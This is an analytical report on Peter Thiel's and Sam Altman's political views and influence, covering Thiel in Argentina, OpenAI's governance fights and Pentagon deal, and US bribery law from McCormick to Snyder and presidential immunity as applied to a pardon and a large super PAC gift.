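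USC Dornsife, part of the University of Southern California, points out a contradiction between the warnings in Thiel's Antichrist lectures and his role, through Palantir, as a chief supplier of government surveillance. The contradiction is only partial, because he fears a world state more than a strong American one, and Palantir sells to the United States and its allies. But he also told his San Francisco audience that America was the natural candidate both to become the Antichrist and to hold it back. If he believes that, he is building tools for a government that he thinks could become the Antichrist.

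Palantir's NHS contract covers England only, and the company may use the data only as the health service instructs. New Lines Magazine's *What Is Peter Thiel up to in Argentina?* therefore exaggerates when it claims that the deal gives Thiel "dominion" over the medical histories of all British citizens. The better objection is that once an army or a hospital system runs on one company's software, replacing it is slow and expensive, so an elected government has less freedom to do so than it appears to have. Palantir's other shareholders also have little power over the company, because Thiel, Karp and a third founder hold special shares that give them just under half of the votes.

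### Argentina

On 12 April 2026 Thiel arrived in Buenos Aires, where he bought a $12 million mansion. People familiar with his thinking told The New York Times for *Why Peter Thiel Is Decamping to the End of the World* (2026) that he went partly because he was worried about the direction of the United States, especially California and its proposed tax. Argentina is also far from any likely nuclear war. Thiel has sought other refuges, including New Zealand, where he became a citizen in 2011, and Malta, where he applied for a passport in 2022.

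Thiel got access to Argentina's government almost at once. Within two weeks he had reportedly met Santiago Caputo, the president's chief strategist, and Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation. On 23 April he met President Javier Milei, who calls himself an anarcho-capitalist, someone who wants markets to replace the state entirely. He later met the economy minister and the head of the central bank. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Peter Thiel meets with Javier Milei in Buenos Aires* reports that Milei's office released only a photograph and a short description of the April meeting. According to The Washington Times (2026), a single source told the *New York Times* that the government had considered offering Thiel residency or citizenship, which Milei's spokesman denied.

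Most of what the public knows about the conversation comes from Milei, who described it on a streaming channel that day. He said they agreed that taxes are theft and discussed no specific investments. According to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei discusses taxes, culture war, politics during 'wonderful' meeting with Peter Thiel* (2026), Thiel asked how liberalism, in the free-market sense, could survive whether or not Milei remained president. Milei replied that the "culture war", an effort to persuade the public, would guarantee it. Thiel had called such efforts hopeless in 2009.

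Milei's opponents made the visit an election issue. Seven deputies led by Kelly Olmos drafted a motion, *Proyecto de Resolución*, rejecting Thiel's 2009 remarks on democracy and calling his reception an affront to Argentina's institutions. It also condemned the government for shutting accredited reporters out of the presidential palace on the day of the meeting. In August hundreds of people protested outside his house, according to Público's *Cientos de personas protestan frente a la casa de Peter Thiel* (2026). Perfil's *Peter Thiel se convierte en blanco de la oposición argentina* (2026) reported that he had become the opposition's symbol of a country that Milei had put up for sale. The government did not seem embarrassed. That month organisers named him as the main speaker at a September forum promoting Milei's model, alongside Sturzenegger and the economy minister, Casado (2026) reported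 in *El magnate Peter Thiel encabezará en Buenos Aires un foro*.

Academic critics see Argentina as more than a refuge. Callison and Gago (2026) argue in *The Extractive State* that it could experiment with its legal and economic system for Silicon Valley's benefit. New Lines Magazine points to the country's cheap energy, its lithium and a bill to allow companies run entirely by AI. These are attractions for an investor like Thiel, and his meetings show that he can put his case to anyone in the government. But nobody has shown that he obtained a contract, a payment or a law through those meetings.

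Argentina also undermines the 2009 essay that Thiel's critics there like to quote, in which he wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. Javier Milei campaigned with a chainsaw, promising to slash the state, and won 56% of the vote in the 2023 runoff. Voters chose the kind of government Thiel had wanted, and they can remove it in 2027.

### Plan or lawful patronage?

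In *The Contrarian*, a biography of Thiel, the journalist Max Chafkin holds him responsible for an ideology of pursuing technological progress with little regard for the harm it does to society. The New Yorker contrasts this with the view of his admirers, who think he associates technology with personal freedom and even salvation. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, calls him one of the leading thinkers of our time.

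The evidence does not show that Thiel has a programme against popular rule. He has never publicly called for cancelling an election or restricting the vote. His candidates had to win votes, and several lost. A jury decided the Gawker case. Most people with strong political beliefs would ask Milei the question Thiel did, since they want their policies to outlast the next election.

Thiel's defenders argue that he has acted legally, and few serious critics say otherwise. Everything described here appears to have been legal, including the parts he kept secret. The more serious worry is that he seems not to care whether he gets what he wants by democratic means, and that he has the money to try several methods. His donations may therefore matter more to democracy than his essay does. The winning candidate who received the most from him was J.D. Vance, who said on a podcast in 2021 that a president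 should defy the courts and is now vice president.

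## Sam Altman's views on democracy, and the comparison with Thiel

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has defended democracy in his writing for ten years, whereas Thiel has published his doubts about it. Altman warned in 2016 that Trump behaved like a dictator, and he says that elected governments should have more power than AI companies. But his own company, which makes ChatGPT, is one of the strongest of these and had a valuation of $852 billion in August 2026. Altman and Thiel are old friends, and critics of technology billionaires tend to treat one or the other as the bigger threat.

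### What Altman has said

In June 2016 Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that gives start-ups money and advice in exchange for shares. That month he published a blog post about Trump. Mic's *A Tech Luminary Nails Why You Should Speak Out Against Trump* reprinted it in full. Altman agreed with Trump that the system was cheating many Americans and that the economy was growing too slowly. But he called Trump "irresponsible in the way dictators are", compared his rise to Germany in the 1930s and accused him of using Hitler's technique of the Big Lie. He wrote that business people could reasonably stay neutral in an ordinary election, but not in this one.

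That October he endorsed Hillary Clinton. He had also founded VotePlz, a non-partisan website that helped people register to vote (Grebey, *Sam Altman's Got a "New Project to Stop Trump"*). After Trump won, Altman interviewed about 100 Trump supporters. Almost everyone he approached was willing to talk but wanted to stay anonymous, fearing a backlash from people in Silicon Valley (Business Insider, 2023).

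Altman told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI hoped to let "wide swaths of the world" elect a board to govern AI. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to experiment with public consultation, but it has never given the public a binding vote.

After Altman told a Senate committee that society and governments as a whole should decide which values AI follows, The New Atlantis examined the idea in 2023. It asked readers to imagine that the inventor of the steam engine had called a summit of monarchs and peasants in 1712 to settle how people should use the engine. Nobody there could have foreseen the industrial revolution. The magazine concluded that Altman could either let the public make decisions about AI or race ahead and build it, but not both.

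This sets the bar too high. Legislatures rarely foresee what a technology will do, and they usually pass laws after the harm appears. Democratic control of AI only requires that elected bodies can change or stop what companies are doing. The magazine's point about speed is stronger, because a company can release several models in the time Congress takes to pass one law. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* also criticizes OpenAI's talk of a democratic process, but argues that people should leave most such questions to families, churches and private businesses, a view Thiel would probably share.

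In July 2024 Altman argued for "democratic AI" in the *Washington Post*. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) reports that he described two possible futures, with "no third option". Either the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI, or authoritarian governments use it to entrench their power. He asked for better security, many more data centres and power plants, rules on exports and foreign investment, and an international body to set norms.

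Altman changed what he meant by "democratic", from people voting on the rules for AI in 2016 to democratic countries building it in 2024, whether or not their citizens controlled it. There is a serious argument for the later position, since voters in democracies would have little say over AI if authoritarian states dominated it. It also suits OpenAI, because Altman's plan to export American AI to friendly states would double as a sales plan, as The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* points out. When OpenAI turned "democratic AI" into a brand in May 2025, *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"* (Hendrix, 2025) asked whether a close partnership with the American government was the best way to promote democracy while it was faltering in the United States.

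By January 2025 Altman had changed his mind about Trump. In December 2024 he pledged $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and the next month he stood beside the president at the White House to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres. That week he posted that watching Trump more carefully had "really changed my perspective on him", and that Trump would be "incredible for the country in many ways" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman has ‘changed his perspective’ on Trump*).

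Altman had always agreed with Trump on the economy more than his 2016 warning suggested. But the warning was mainly about dictatorship, and Trump had since tried to overturn the result of the 2020 election. Altman did not explain what he had seen that eased that concern. OpenAI now needed the government's goodwill for its data centres, which is an obvious motive, though nobody can show that it was the real one.

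On 4 July 2025 Altman declared himself "politically homeless" (Lutz, 2025, *Sam Altman slams Democratic Party, declares himself ‘politically homeless’*). He wrote that he believed in letting people get very rich and then sharing the wealth widely, and that the Democrats had moved away from this.

Altman returned to the theme of democratic control in April 2026, writing on his blog that the "democratic process" had to remain "more powerful than companies" and that a few AI labs should not make the most important decisions about the future (Altman, 2026). In September he named concentration of power as one of the two main dangers of AI, along with losing control of the systems (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*). Some of this may have been aimed at a competitor, as TechRadar read similar remarks in August as a reference to Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

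On election night in November, as Democrats were winning Congress, Altman posted that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence". *Sam Altman Makes Weird Tweet After Bruising Midterm Results* (Tangermann, 2026) interpreted the post as an early attempt to court the party. The timing fits that reading, but Altman had said nearly the same thing two months earlier while sharing a stage with Trump's commerce secretary, according to *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (Axios, 2026).

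### The board that dismissed him

Altman once had a good answer for people who worried about his power. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told a Bloomberg conference in June 2023. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board still controlled that company and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors.

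Four directors voted to fire Altman on 17 November. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

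OpenAI's directors had full legal power to dismiss their chief executive, but they could not keep him out because nearly everyone who made the company valuable could move to Microsoft within a week. The staff also had money at stake. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale depended on the company surviving.

The staff also had a better reason, since directors who remove a popular leader without explaining why can hardly expect people to accept it. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has since said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Altman wrote in April 2026 that he was not proud of "handling myself badly"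 in the conflict.

Chowdhury, who used to work at Twitter, wrote a month after the dismissal that it had left OpenAI looking more like an ordinary business, with a board much like any other start-up's.

### Two attorneys general

The next check came from state attorneys general, who protect the assets of charities. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and to end the nonprofit's control of that business. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so those states' elected attorneys general, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, could have asked a court to block the plan. Elon Musk, who co-founded the company with Altman, was already suing OpenAI. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

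The restructuring took effect that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. OpenAI also promised the attorneys general that a safety committee could halt a model's release, and that directors would disregard shareholders' interests when deciding safety questions. But almost the same people, including Altman, sit on both boards, so the foundation largely supervises itself.

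Jennings and Bonta achieved more than the 2023 board partly because OpenAI could not escape its charitable obligations by moving to Microsoft, whereas its employees could threaten to leave for Microsoft when the board removed Altman. They also asked for less, since neither tried to remove him.

### Altman and Trump's government

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. Hours earlier the Trump administration had announced that it would blacklist Anthropic, which had refused a contract without explicit bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose their own targets, as a "supply-chain risk". Altman had supported Anthropic's position earlier that week, and he admitted that his own deal was rushed (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). He later said that the deal had looked "opportunistic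 and sloppy" and that he was adding limits (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’*).

Altman defended the deal on democratic grounds. He wrote that he was surprised so many critics trusted unelected executives more than officials who answer to Congress and voters. He was "terrified" of AI companies behaving as if they outranked the state. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations’* asked which government he meant, since OpenAI operates almost everywhere, and predicted that he would not defer as readily to a Democratic president. His dealings with the new Democratic Congress from January will provide some evidence.

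Altman makes an exception to his principle of deferring to the government. He said that OpenAI would refuse to carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal, because it would violate the Constitution, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). A company that decides for itself what the Constitution forbids is acting as a check on the government, much as Anthropic did. The two companies seem to disagree less about this limit than about how to protect it. Anthropic wanted explicit bans in the contract, while OpenAI allowed "all lawful purposes", cited existing laws and planned to have its software refuse forbidden requests. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Altman's critics that the contract seemed to bind the Pentagon to current surveillance law, but that the Pentagon could rewrite its own policies on autonomous weapons whenever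 it wanted.

Altman also called the blacklisting of Anthropic "a very bad decision" and asked the Pentagon to reverse it. He had a selfish reason to object, because OpenAI could suffer the same penalty one day, but saying nothing would have been easier and would have hurt a rival.

He has been less willing to defer when legislators propose rules for OpenAI. In 2023 he asked the Senate for a federal agency to license the most powerful models. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", according to a summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. In September 2026 he told Axios that he had expected Congress to act after his 2023 testimony. OpenAI had just voluntarily let the administration review its Astra model before release. The White House does not plan to publish the framework behind that review,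 so the public cannot judge how strict it was.

### The *New Yorker* profile

In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The reporters spoke to more than 100 people, most of whom described a man with an unrelenting drive for power, according to Mother Jones (2026), whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright. The article also described memos in which Sutskever, Amodei and other staff listed what they saw as Altman's deceptions. Some directors took the memos as proof that he "could not be trusted", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Sutskever and Amodei now run companies that compete with OpenAI, which is a reason for caution, but they compiled the memos while they still worked with Altman.

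Days later someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, but nobody was hurt. Altman wrote his April blog post that night. He called the article "incendiary" and said he had underestimated the power of words. He did not rebut particular allegations, but admitted to being "conflict-averse" and apologised to people he had hurt. He compared the wish to control advanced AI to Tolkien's ring of power, which makes people "do crazy things", and proposed that nobody should have the ring.

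Few critics thought this was enough. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* condemned the attack but found Altman's call for calm hollow because he had spent a decade warning about AI. It also questioned what he meant by working within the democratic process. OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill that would limit AI companies' liability for serious harm if they published safety reports. Platformer described this as a company writing rules to limit its own accountability.

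In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus asks whether Altman should decide alone to release a model that could help someone build a bioweapon. Marcus thinks the allegations in a profile of Altman make the answer obvious. But his demand for outside review would be just as reasonable if every allegation were false, because honest people also misjudge risks.

### How the two men are connected

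Altman sold his first company in 2012 and used the proceeds to start a venture fund. Thiel was its largest outside investor, according to Fore (2026) in *Sam Altman reveals the investing advice billionaire Peter Thiel gave him*. In 2015 Altman made him a part-time partner at Y Combinator, an exception to its practice of avoiding people from other investment firms, as Altman (2015) explained in *Welcome Peter*. Thiel's complaint that technology had stagnated steered Altman towards harder scientific projects such as AI, according to Hagey (2025) in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*. OpenAI named Thiel among its backers when it launched in December 2015, and his Founders Fund later bought shares in it.

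Altman and Thiel's friendship survived the 2016 election. When Thiel gave $1.25 million to support Trump that October, critics demanded that Y Combinator drop him, and Ellen Pao, a former head of Reddit, ended her diversity group's work with the firm. Altman refused to drop him. "I don't think you lose your right to fairness if you're a billionaire," he told The Intercept (2016). The article's reporter disclosed that Thiel's lawyer in the Gawker case was also suing him. Altman also said he would cut ties if Thiel said some of the things Trump said. Fortune (2016) noted that Thiel had called women's votes a problem for "capitalist democracy". Thiel and Y Combinator parted in 2017 without giving a reason.

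It is democratic to stay friends with someone whose politics you oppose, and Altman defended his friendship with Thiel on those grounds. The friendship was harder to reconcile with Altman's claim that this was not an ordinary election.

### Point by point

Samo Burja, who runs a political risk consultancy, said that Altman responds to conventional wisdom with "Yes, and" while Thiel responds with "No, but" (Mollman, 2023, *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and Peter Thiel each tick differently*). Burja was talking about business, but the description also fits their politics.

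| | Thiel | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Stated view of elections | Wrote in 2009 that freedom and democracy were incompatible, but has never proposed ending elections | Says the democratic process should outrank companies |
| Who should control AI | Fears a world authority and sees regulation as a step towards one | Wants governments and the public to decide, but opposed compulsory vetting in 2025 |
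| Political money | At least $35 million for candidates since 2012, nearly all Republicans | $250,000 to a pro-Biden super PAC in 2020 and $1 million to Trump's inauguration |
| Offices and companies | No public office. Chairs Palantir and shares just under half its votes with two co-founders | No public office. Runs OpenAI without owning shares in it, and has stakes in about 400 other companies |
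| Response when checked | Secretly funded the lawsuit that bankrupted Gawker, and gave $3 million to fight California's billionaire tax | Regained his job after the board fired him, and left the nonprofit in control after two attorneys general intervened |

Fore puts Altman's fortune at $3.3 billion, about an eighth of Thiel's. The table understates the political money around Altman, because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund the AI industry's main super PAC. Altman owns no OpenAI shares, but he can still have conflicts of interest because OpenAI can do business with companies he has invested in.

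### How typical they are

David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 founders and leaders of technology companies for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019), and compared them with campaign donors and the general public. The founders were liberal on redistribution, social issues and globalisation, but conservative on regulation. Only about a quarter wanted a government limited to defence and police.

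The researchers also surveyed Stanford undergraduates to test whether people acquire these views by getting rich in technology. Computer science students were already more opposed to regulation than biology students, which suggests that the industry's views come partly from attracting people who dislike regulation.

Altman wants to share wealth widely and regulate lightly, which puts him close to the typical founder surveyed, while Thiel, a libertarian, is not. But most of the founders were not billionaires, the questions were about policy rather than democracy, and the survey came before several of the richest men in technology moved towards Trump.

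For *A Class for Itself?* (2021), Hilke Brockmann, Wiebke Drews and John Torpey started from the *Forbes* list of the 100 richest people in technology and used software to analyse what they had published, because billionaires seldom fill in questionnaires. The material included almost 50,000 tweets from 30 of them and statements from their charitable foundations. The tech billionaires expressed a more meritocratic view than ordinary American Twitter users did. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they linked democracy with power, but the billionaires tended to deny a connection between democracy and money, while ordinary users did not.

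Thirty people's tweets are weak evidence, and a billionaire's public posts may reflect a press office's advice. Altman did not fit the pattern in 2016, when he wrote that "broken campaign finance laws" had produced ineffective career politicians. In 2026, when his company's president was a leading political donor, Altman's warnings about concentrated power were mostly about control of AI.

### Which of them is more dangerous?

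People who fear Thiel more can point out that only he, of the two, has questioned whether democracy works. Someone who doubts democracy has less reason to protect it when doing so is against his interests, and the most successful politician Thiel has funded, JD Vance, has talked about defying the courts. Thiel is also much richer than Altman and spends far more on politics. But several of the candidates he funded lost, and the winners must face voters again. His opinions are also easier to guard against because he published them, and the founders' survey suggests few of his peers share them.

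The case against Altman rests on the technology he controls. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) argues that AI companies say they respect democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. Altman wrote in 2025 that ChatGPT was in some sense "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived". If so, his talk of democracy may make people less wary of him than they should be. He has also opposed rules that would have put his principle into practice, such as compulsory vetting.

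Altman does not control AI as a whole, since Google and Anthropic have models about as strong as OpenAI's. Anyone who replaced him would also face the same incentives. His repeated promises to defer to elected governments weaken the charge of hypocrisy, because they give critics a standard to hold him to.

Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, thinks the debate about chief executives' character helps them, because they would rather have the public discuss their opinions than regulate their companies. Altman's history supports this. He said in 2023 that the board should be able to fire him, but when it did, the dismissal did not last. Under his leadership, OpenAI later tried to escape its nonprofit's control, and two attorneys general prevented it. He professed much the same belief in accountability both times, and the result depended on how much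 power the people checking him had.

Attitudes to democracy still matter when the law leaves a decision to one person or company, as it largely does with the release of an AI model. The attitudes of people a patron helps into office matter too, because officials can weaken the courts and laws that are supposed to restrain them. People who expect AI to transform government within a few years therefore have more reason to worry about the powers of OpenAI's chief executive, whoever holds the job, while those who expect AI to remain a fairly ordinary product have more reason to worry about the vice president whose political career Thiel paid to launch.

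## US bribery law and the pardon of Binance's founder

No prosecutor has charged any of the American donors described so far with bribery, a crime that the Supreme Court has made harder and harder to prove since 1991. In October 2025 President Trump pardoned Changpeng Zhao, the billionaire founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which had done business with the Trump family's crypto company. Critics say Zhao paid for the pardon, and his lawyer denies it. By early December 2026 nobody had faced a criminal charge over the pardon. Even a prosecutor who believed the critics would have trouble winning a case.

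### The bribery statutes

Federal prosecutors mostly rely on five crimes.

| Crime | Whom it covers | What prosecutors must prove | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery, section 201(b) | Federal officials and people who pay them | A corrupt exchange of something of value for influence over an official act | 15 years |
| Gratuity, section 201(c) | Federal officials and people who pay them | A gift "for or because of" an official act | 2 years |
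| Section 666 | State and local officials, and others working for bodies that get more than $10,000 a year in federal money | A corrupt payment connected with business worth $5,000 or more | 10 years |
| Honest-services fraud | Officials at any level and some private employees | A scheme involving a bribe or kickback that uses the post or electronic communications | 20 years |
| Extortion under the Hobbs Act | Mostly state and local officials | A payment the official was not owed, taken in return for official acts | 20 years |

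A payment is a bribe if the two sides agree on it before the official act, even if the money arrives later. A gratuity is a payment given as a reward or thanks, with no prior agreement. An official who accepts a bribe and then does nothing in return is still guilty, and so is someone who offers a bribe that the official refuses.

Section 201 also covers bribes paid to "any other person or entity" than the official, so a payment to a relative's company or a super PAC can count. It covers a gratuity only if the official receives it "personally". A billionaire who gives $25 million to a super PAC to thank a senator for a vote therefore probably commits no crime, as long as the two had not agreed on it beforehand.

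The Supreme Court narrowed the gratuity law further in 1999. A trade association had given Mike Espy, the agriculture secretary, about $5,900 in gifts, including tennis tickets and luggage. The justices ruled unanimously that prosecutors must connect a gift to a specific official act, not just show that it was meant to win the official's general goodwill.

Prosecutors once used honest-services fraud much more widely, including against officials who hid a conflict of interest. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited the crime to schemes involving bribes or kickbacks. An official who secretly makes decisions that enrich his own company therefore doesn't commit it unless he also takes a bribe or kickback.

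### Campaign gifts need an explicit promise

In 1984 Robert McCormick, a West Virginia legislator, told a lobbyist for foreign-trained doctors that his campaign was expensive and that he had not heard from the doctors. The lobbyist brought him envelopes of cash. McCormick sponsored a law that helped the doctors keep practising, and took more cash after it passed. A jury convicted him of extortion.

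The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *McCormick v. United States* (1991). It held that campaign contributions are extortion only if the official takes them in return for "an explicit promise or undertaking" to perform or not perform an official act. Justice Byron White reasoned that legislators constantly support bills that help their donors, so if it were a crime to accept a contribution and then cast a helpful vote, nearly every elected politician would be guilty.

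A year later, in *Evans v. United States*, Justice Anthony Kennedy added that the two sides need not put the bargain into words, because otherwise "knowing winks and nods" would let people evade the law. Many lower courts accept this. They require an agreement that both sides clearly understood, but a jury may infer it from the two sides' conduct.

Prosecutors can meet this standard. Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House, controlled a nonprofit that took about $60 million from the power company FirstEnergy and its affiliates. He then pushed through a $1.3 billion rescue of two nuclear plants. A jury convicted him in 2023, a judge sentenced him to 20 years, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. But prosecutors had recordings, bank records and co-operating witnesses, and Householder had spent some of the money on himself.

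### What counts as an official act

Jonnie Williams, whose company sold a dietary supplement made from a compound in tobacco, gave Virginia's governor, Bob McDonnell, and his wife more than $175,000 in loans and gifts, including a Rolex. Williams wanted the state's universities to study the supplement. McDonnell arranged meetings for him with state officials and held a launch event at the governor's mansion. A jury convicted McDonnell, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the verdict in *McDonnell v. United States* (2016).

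Chief Justice John Roberts set out a test with two parts:

1. There must be a specific matter that involves a formal exercise of government power, such as a lawsuit, an agency's decision or a committee hearing. Promoting business in Virginia is too general.
2. The official must make a decision or take an action on that matter, or agree to. Pressing another official to act also counts, and so does advising one while intending the advice to be the basis for an official act.

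Arranging a meeting, making a call or hosting an event does not meet the test by itself, though a jury may treat it as evidence of a larger bargain. Roberts called the case "distasteful" but worried that a broader test would let prosecutors charge any official who took a campaign donation and later helped the donor contact an agency.

An official can therefore sell access without committing federal bribery, provided he doesn't also agree to influence a specific decision. This is a large exemption because access is worth money, as the experiment on donors' requests for meetings with members of Congress suggests. Prosecutors can still win convictions. An appeals court overturned the conviction of Sheldon Silver, the former speaker of New York's state assembly, because of *McDonnell*, but a second jury convicted him under the new test.

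### Snyder and the $13,000 cheque

In 2013 the city of Portage, Indiana, bought five rubbish trucks from a local dealer for about $1.1 million. The next year the dealer wrote a $13,000 cheque to the mayor, James Snyder. Snyder said it paid for consulting. A jury convicted him under section 666 and the judge sentenced him to 21 months in prison. In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), six Supreme Court justices reversed the conviction, holding that section 666 covers bribes but not gratuities.

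Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave six reasons, beginning with the text. Section 666 requires an official to act "corruptly", a word that appears in the federal bribery clause but not in the gratuity clause. His second reason was the law's history. Congress copied the gratuity clause into section 666 in 1984, then replaced it two years later with words closer to the bribery clause. His third was that Congress normally puts the two crimes in separate provisions, and section 666 has only one.

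His argument about sentences is probably the best of the six. A cabinet secretary who accepts an illegal gratuity faces at most two years in prison, but on the government's reading of section 666, a school board member who took the same gift would face up to ten.

Another reason is that states and cities already regulate gifts to their officials, with different limits. Kansas allows gifts under $40 a year, and Indiana towns have set limits from $50 to $300. A federal ban would override those choices for about 19 million people. The last reason is that people might not know which gifts would be crimes under a federal ban. The government replied that it would not prosecute "innocuous" gifts, but it could not say which gifts those were. Kavanaugh asked whether students could buy their professor dinner at Chipotle, and whether a steak dinner would make it a crime.

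Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, called this a reading "only today's Court could love". Section 666 applies to officials who intend to be "influenced or rewarded", and a reward ordinarily means a payment after the fact. Kavanaugh answered that "rewarded" covers an official who agrees to a bribe beforehand and collects it afterwards. Jackson also thought that the word "corruptly" already protects the professor, because accepting a thank-you dinner isn't corrupt. She pointed out that the gratuity cases prosecutors had brought "do not remotely resemble" holiday tips and gift baskets, in a passage quoted by the legal news site Above the Law.

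Jackson has the stronger argument about the cases. Nobody had shown that prosecutors were pursuing teachers, and Snyder had gone to the dealer and asked for money. The majority replied that people should not have to rely on prosecutors' restraint, a point that SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Court, lists among the main grounds of the ruling. The two sides seem close to even on the text. That favours Snyder, as Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately, because judges traditionally give the defendant the benefit of a reasonable doubt about what a criminal law means.

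Many defence lawyers had welcomed the result, but lawyers at Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2024), a firm with a white-collar defence practice, accused the majority of putting policy first and the text last. In *Homestyle Fare*, law professor Teachout (2024) found the ruling baffling unless the justices wanted to play down their own conduct, a reference to the gifts some of them have taken from rich friends. Nobody can test that explanation, and the majority's legal reasons can be judged without it.

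*Snyder* makes the timing of the agreement decisive. If a data-centre developer paid a county commissioner $50,000 one month after a favourable zoning vote, prosecutors in much of the country could, before 2024, have charged both with a federal crime without proving any prior deal. Now they must prove that the two agreed on the payment before the vote, and a developer known for rewarding officials may not need to discuss it beforehand. State law may still forbid the payment, but Indiana had no general ban on gratuities to local officials, and neither the state nor Portage ever charged or disciplined Snyder over the cheque.

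The ruling did not change the law for federal officials, who still may not accept gratuities.

### Proving a president's bribe

Five days after *Snyder*, the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. United States* (2024) when a former president can be prosecuted for what he did in office. Roberts wrote for the majority that a president has absolute immunity when he uses powers that the Constitution gives to him alone. He has at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts, and prosecutors can overcome it only by showing that the case would not intrude on the work of the executive branch. He has no immunity for unofficial acts. Even the government's lawyer had conceded that Congress cannot regulate the pardon power.

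Bribery is still illegal for presidents. Signing a pardon is an official act, but taking money for it is not part of the job, and the Constitution names bribery as a ground for impeachment. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined most of the majority opinion, wrote that the government may prosecute a president who accepts a bribe. She objected to the majority's rule that official acts with immunity can't be used as evidence at trial, even when the charge concerns something else.

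Barrett used bribery as her example. She wrote that leaving out "any mention" of the official act "would hamstring the prosecution", because jurors must hear about both halves of an exchange to understand it. She thought judges could prevent unfairness with the ordinary rules of evidence.

Roberts replied in the opinion's third footnote that prosecutors may use the public record to show that the president performed the act, and may present evidence of what he demanded, received or agreed to accept in return. They may not use testimony or private records from the president or his advisers "probing the official act itself", because that would invite the jury to judge his motives.

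The footnote is difficult to apply to bribery because a bribery case is about motive. If a president pardoned a businessman who had paid his family, and an aide heard him say he signed because of the payment, the footnote would let jurors see the pardon and the bank transfer but could keep out the aide's account. If the aide had instead carried the president's demand for money to the businessman, a judge would probably allow the evidence, because it would concern what the president demanded. Many conversations would cover both the demand and the reason for the pardon. No president has ever stood trial for bribery, so no court has had to separate the two kinds of evidence.

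Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that a president who takes a bribe in exchange for a pardon would now be immune. The footnote suggests that such a president could still be charged, but a conviction would probably be difficult, since only a recorded or witnessed deal would be easy to prove under Roberts's rule.

A prosecutor would also have to wait. The Justice Department has held since 1973 that it cannot charge a sitting president.

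### A $25 million gift followed by a favourable order

Suppose a technology billionaire gives $25 million to a super PAC that supports the sitting president. Three months later, the president signs an order that his company had wanted. Section 201(b) applies to these facts as follows:

1. *Something of value.* The gift probably qualifies, because a bribe may go to another entity.
2. *A public official.* The president qualifies, according to a 1974 Justice Department memo that Barrett cited. A challenger who makes a promise during a campaign probably does not, because section 201 covers only officials and people already selected for office.
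3. *An official act.* Signing an order on a specific subject qualifies. If the donor had got only a dinner and a sympathetic hearing, the case would end here.
4. *An explicit bargain.* Nothing in these facts shows one. The president may have wanted the order anyway, and the donor may have given because he knew that.
5. *Corrupt intent.* Prosecutors would normally prove this with the same evidence as the bargain, so without one they would have little to show.

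If the donor had written, even in a single message, that he would send the money once the president agreed to sign, both men would have committed a serious crime. If he sent the money afterwards in gratitude, with no earlier agreement, it would not be a bribe. It probably would not be an illegal gratuity either, because the president did not receive it personally.

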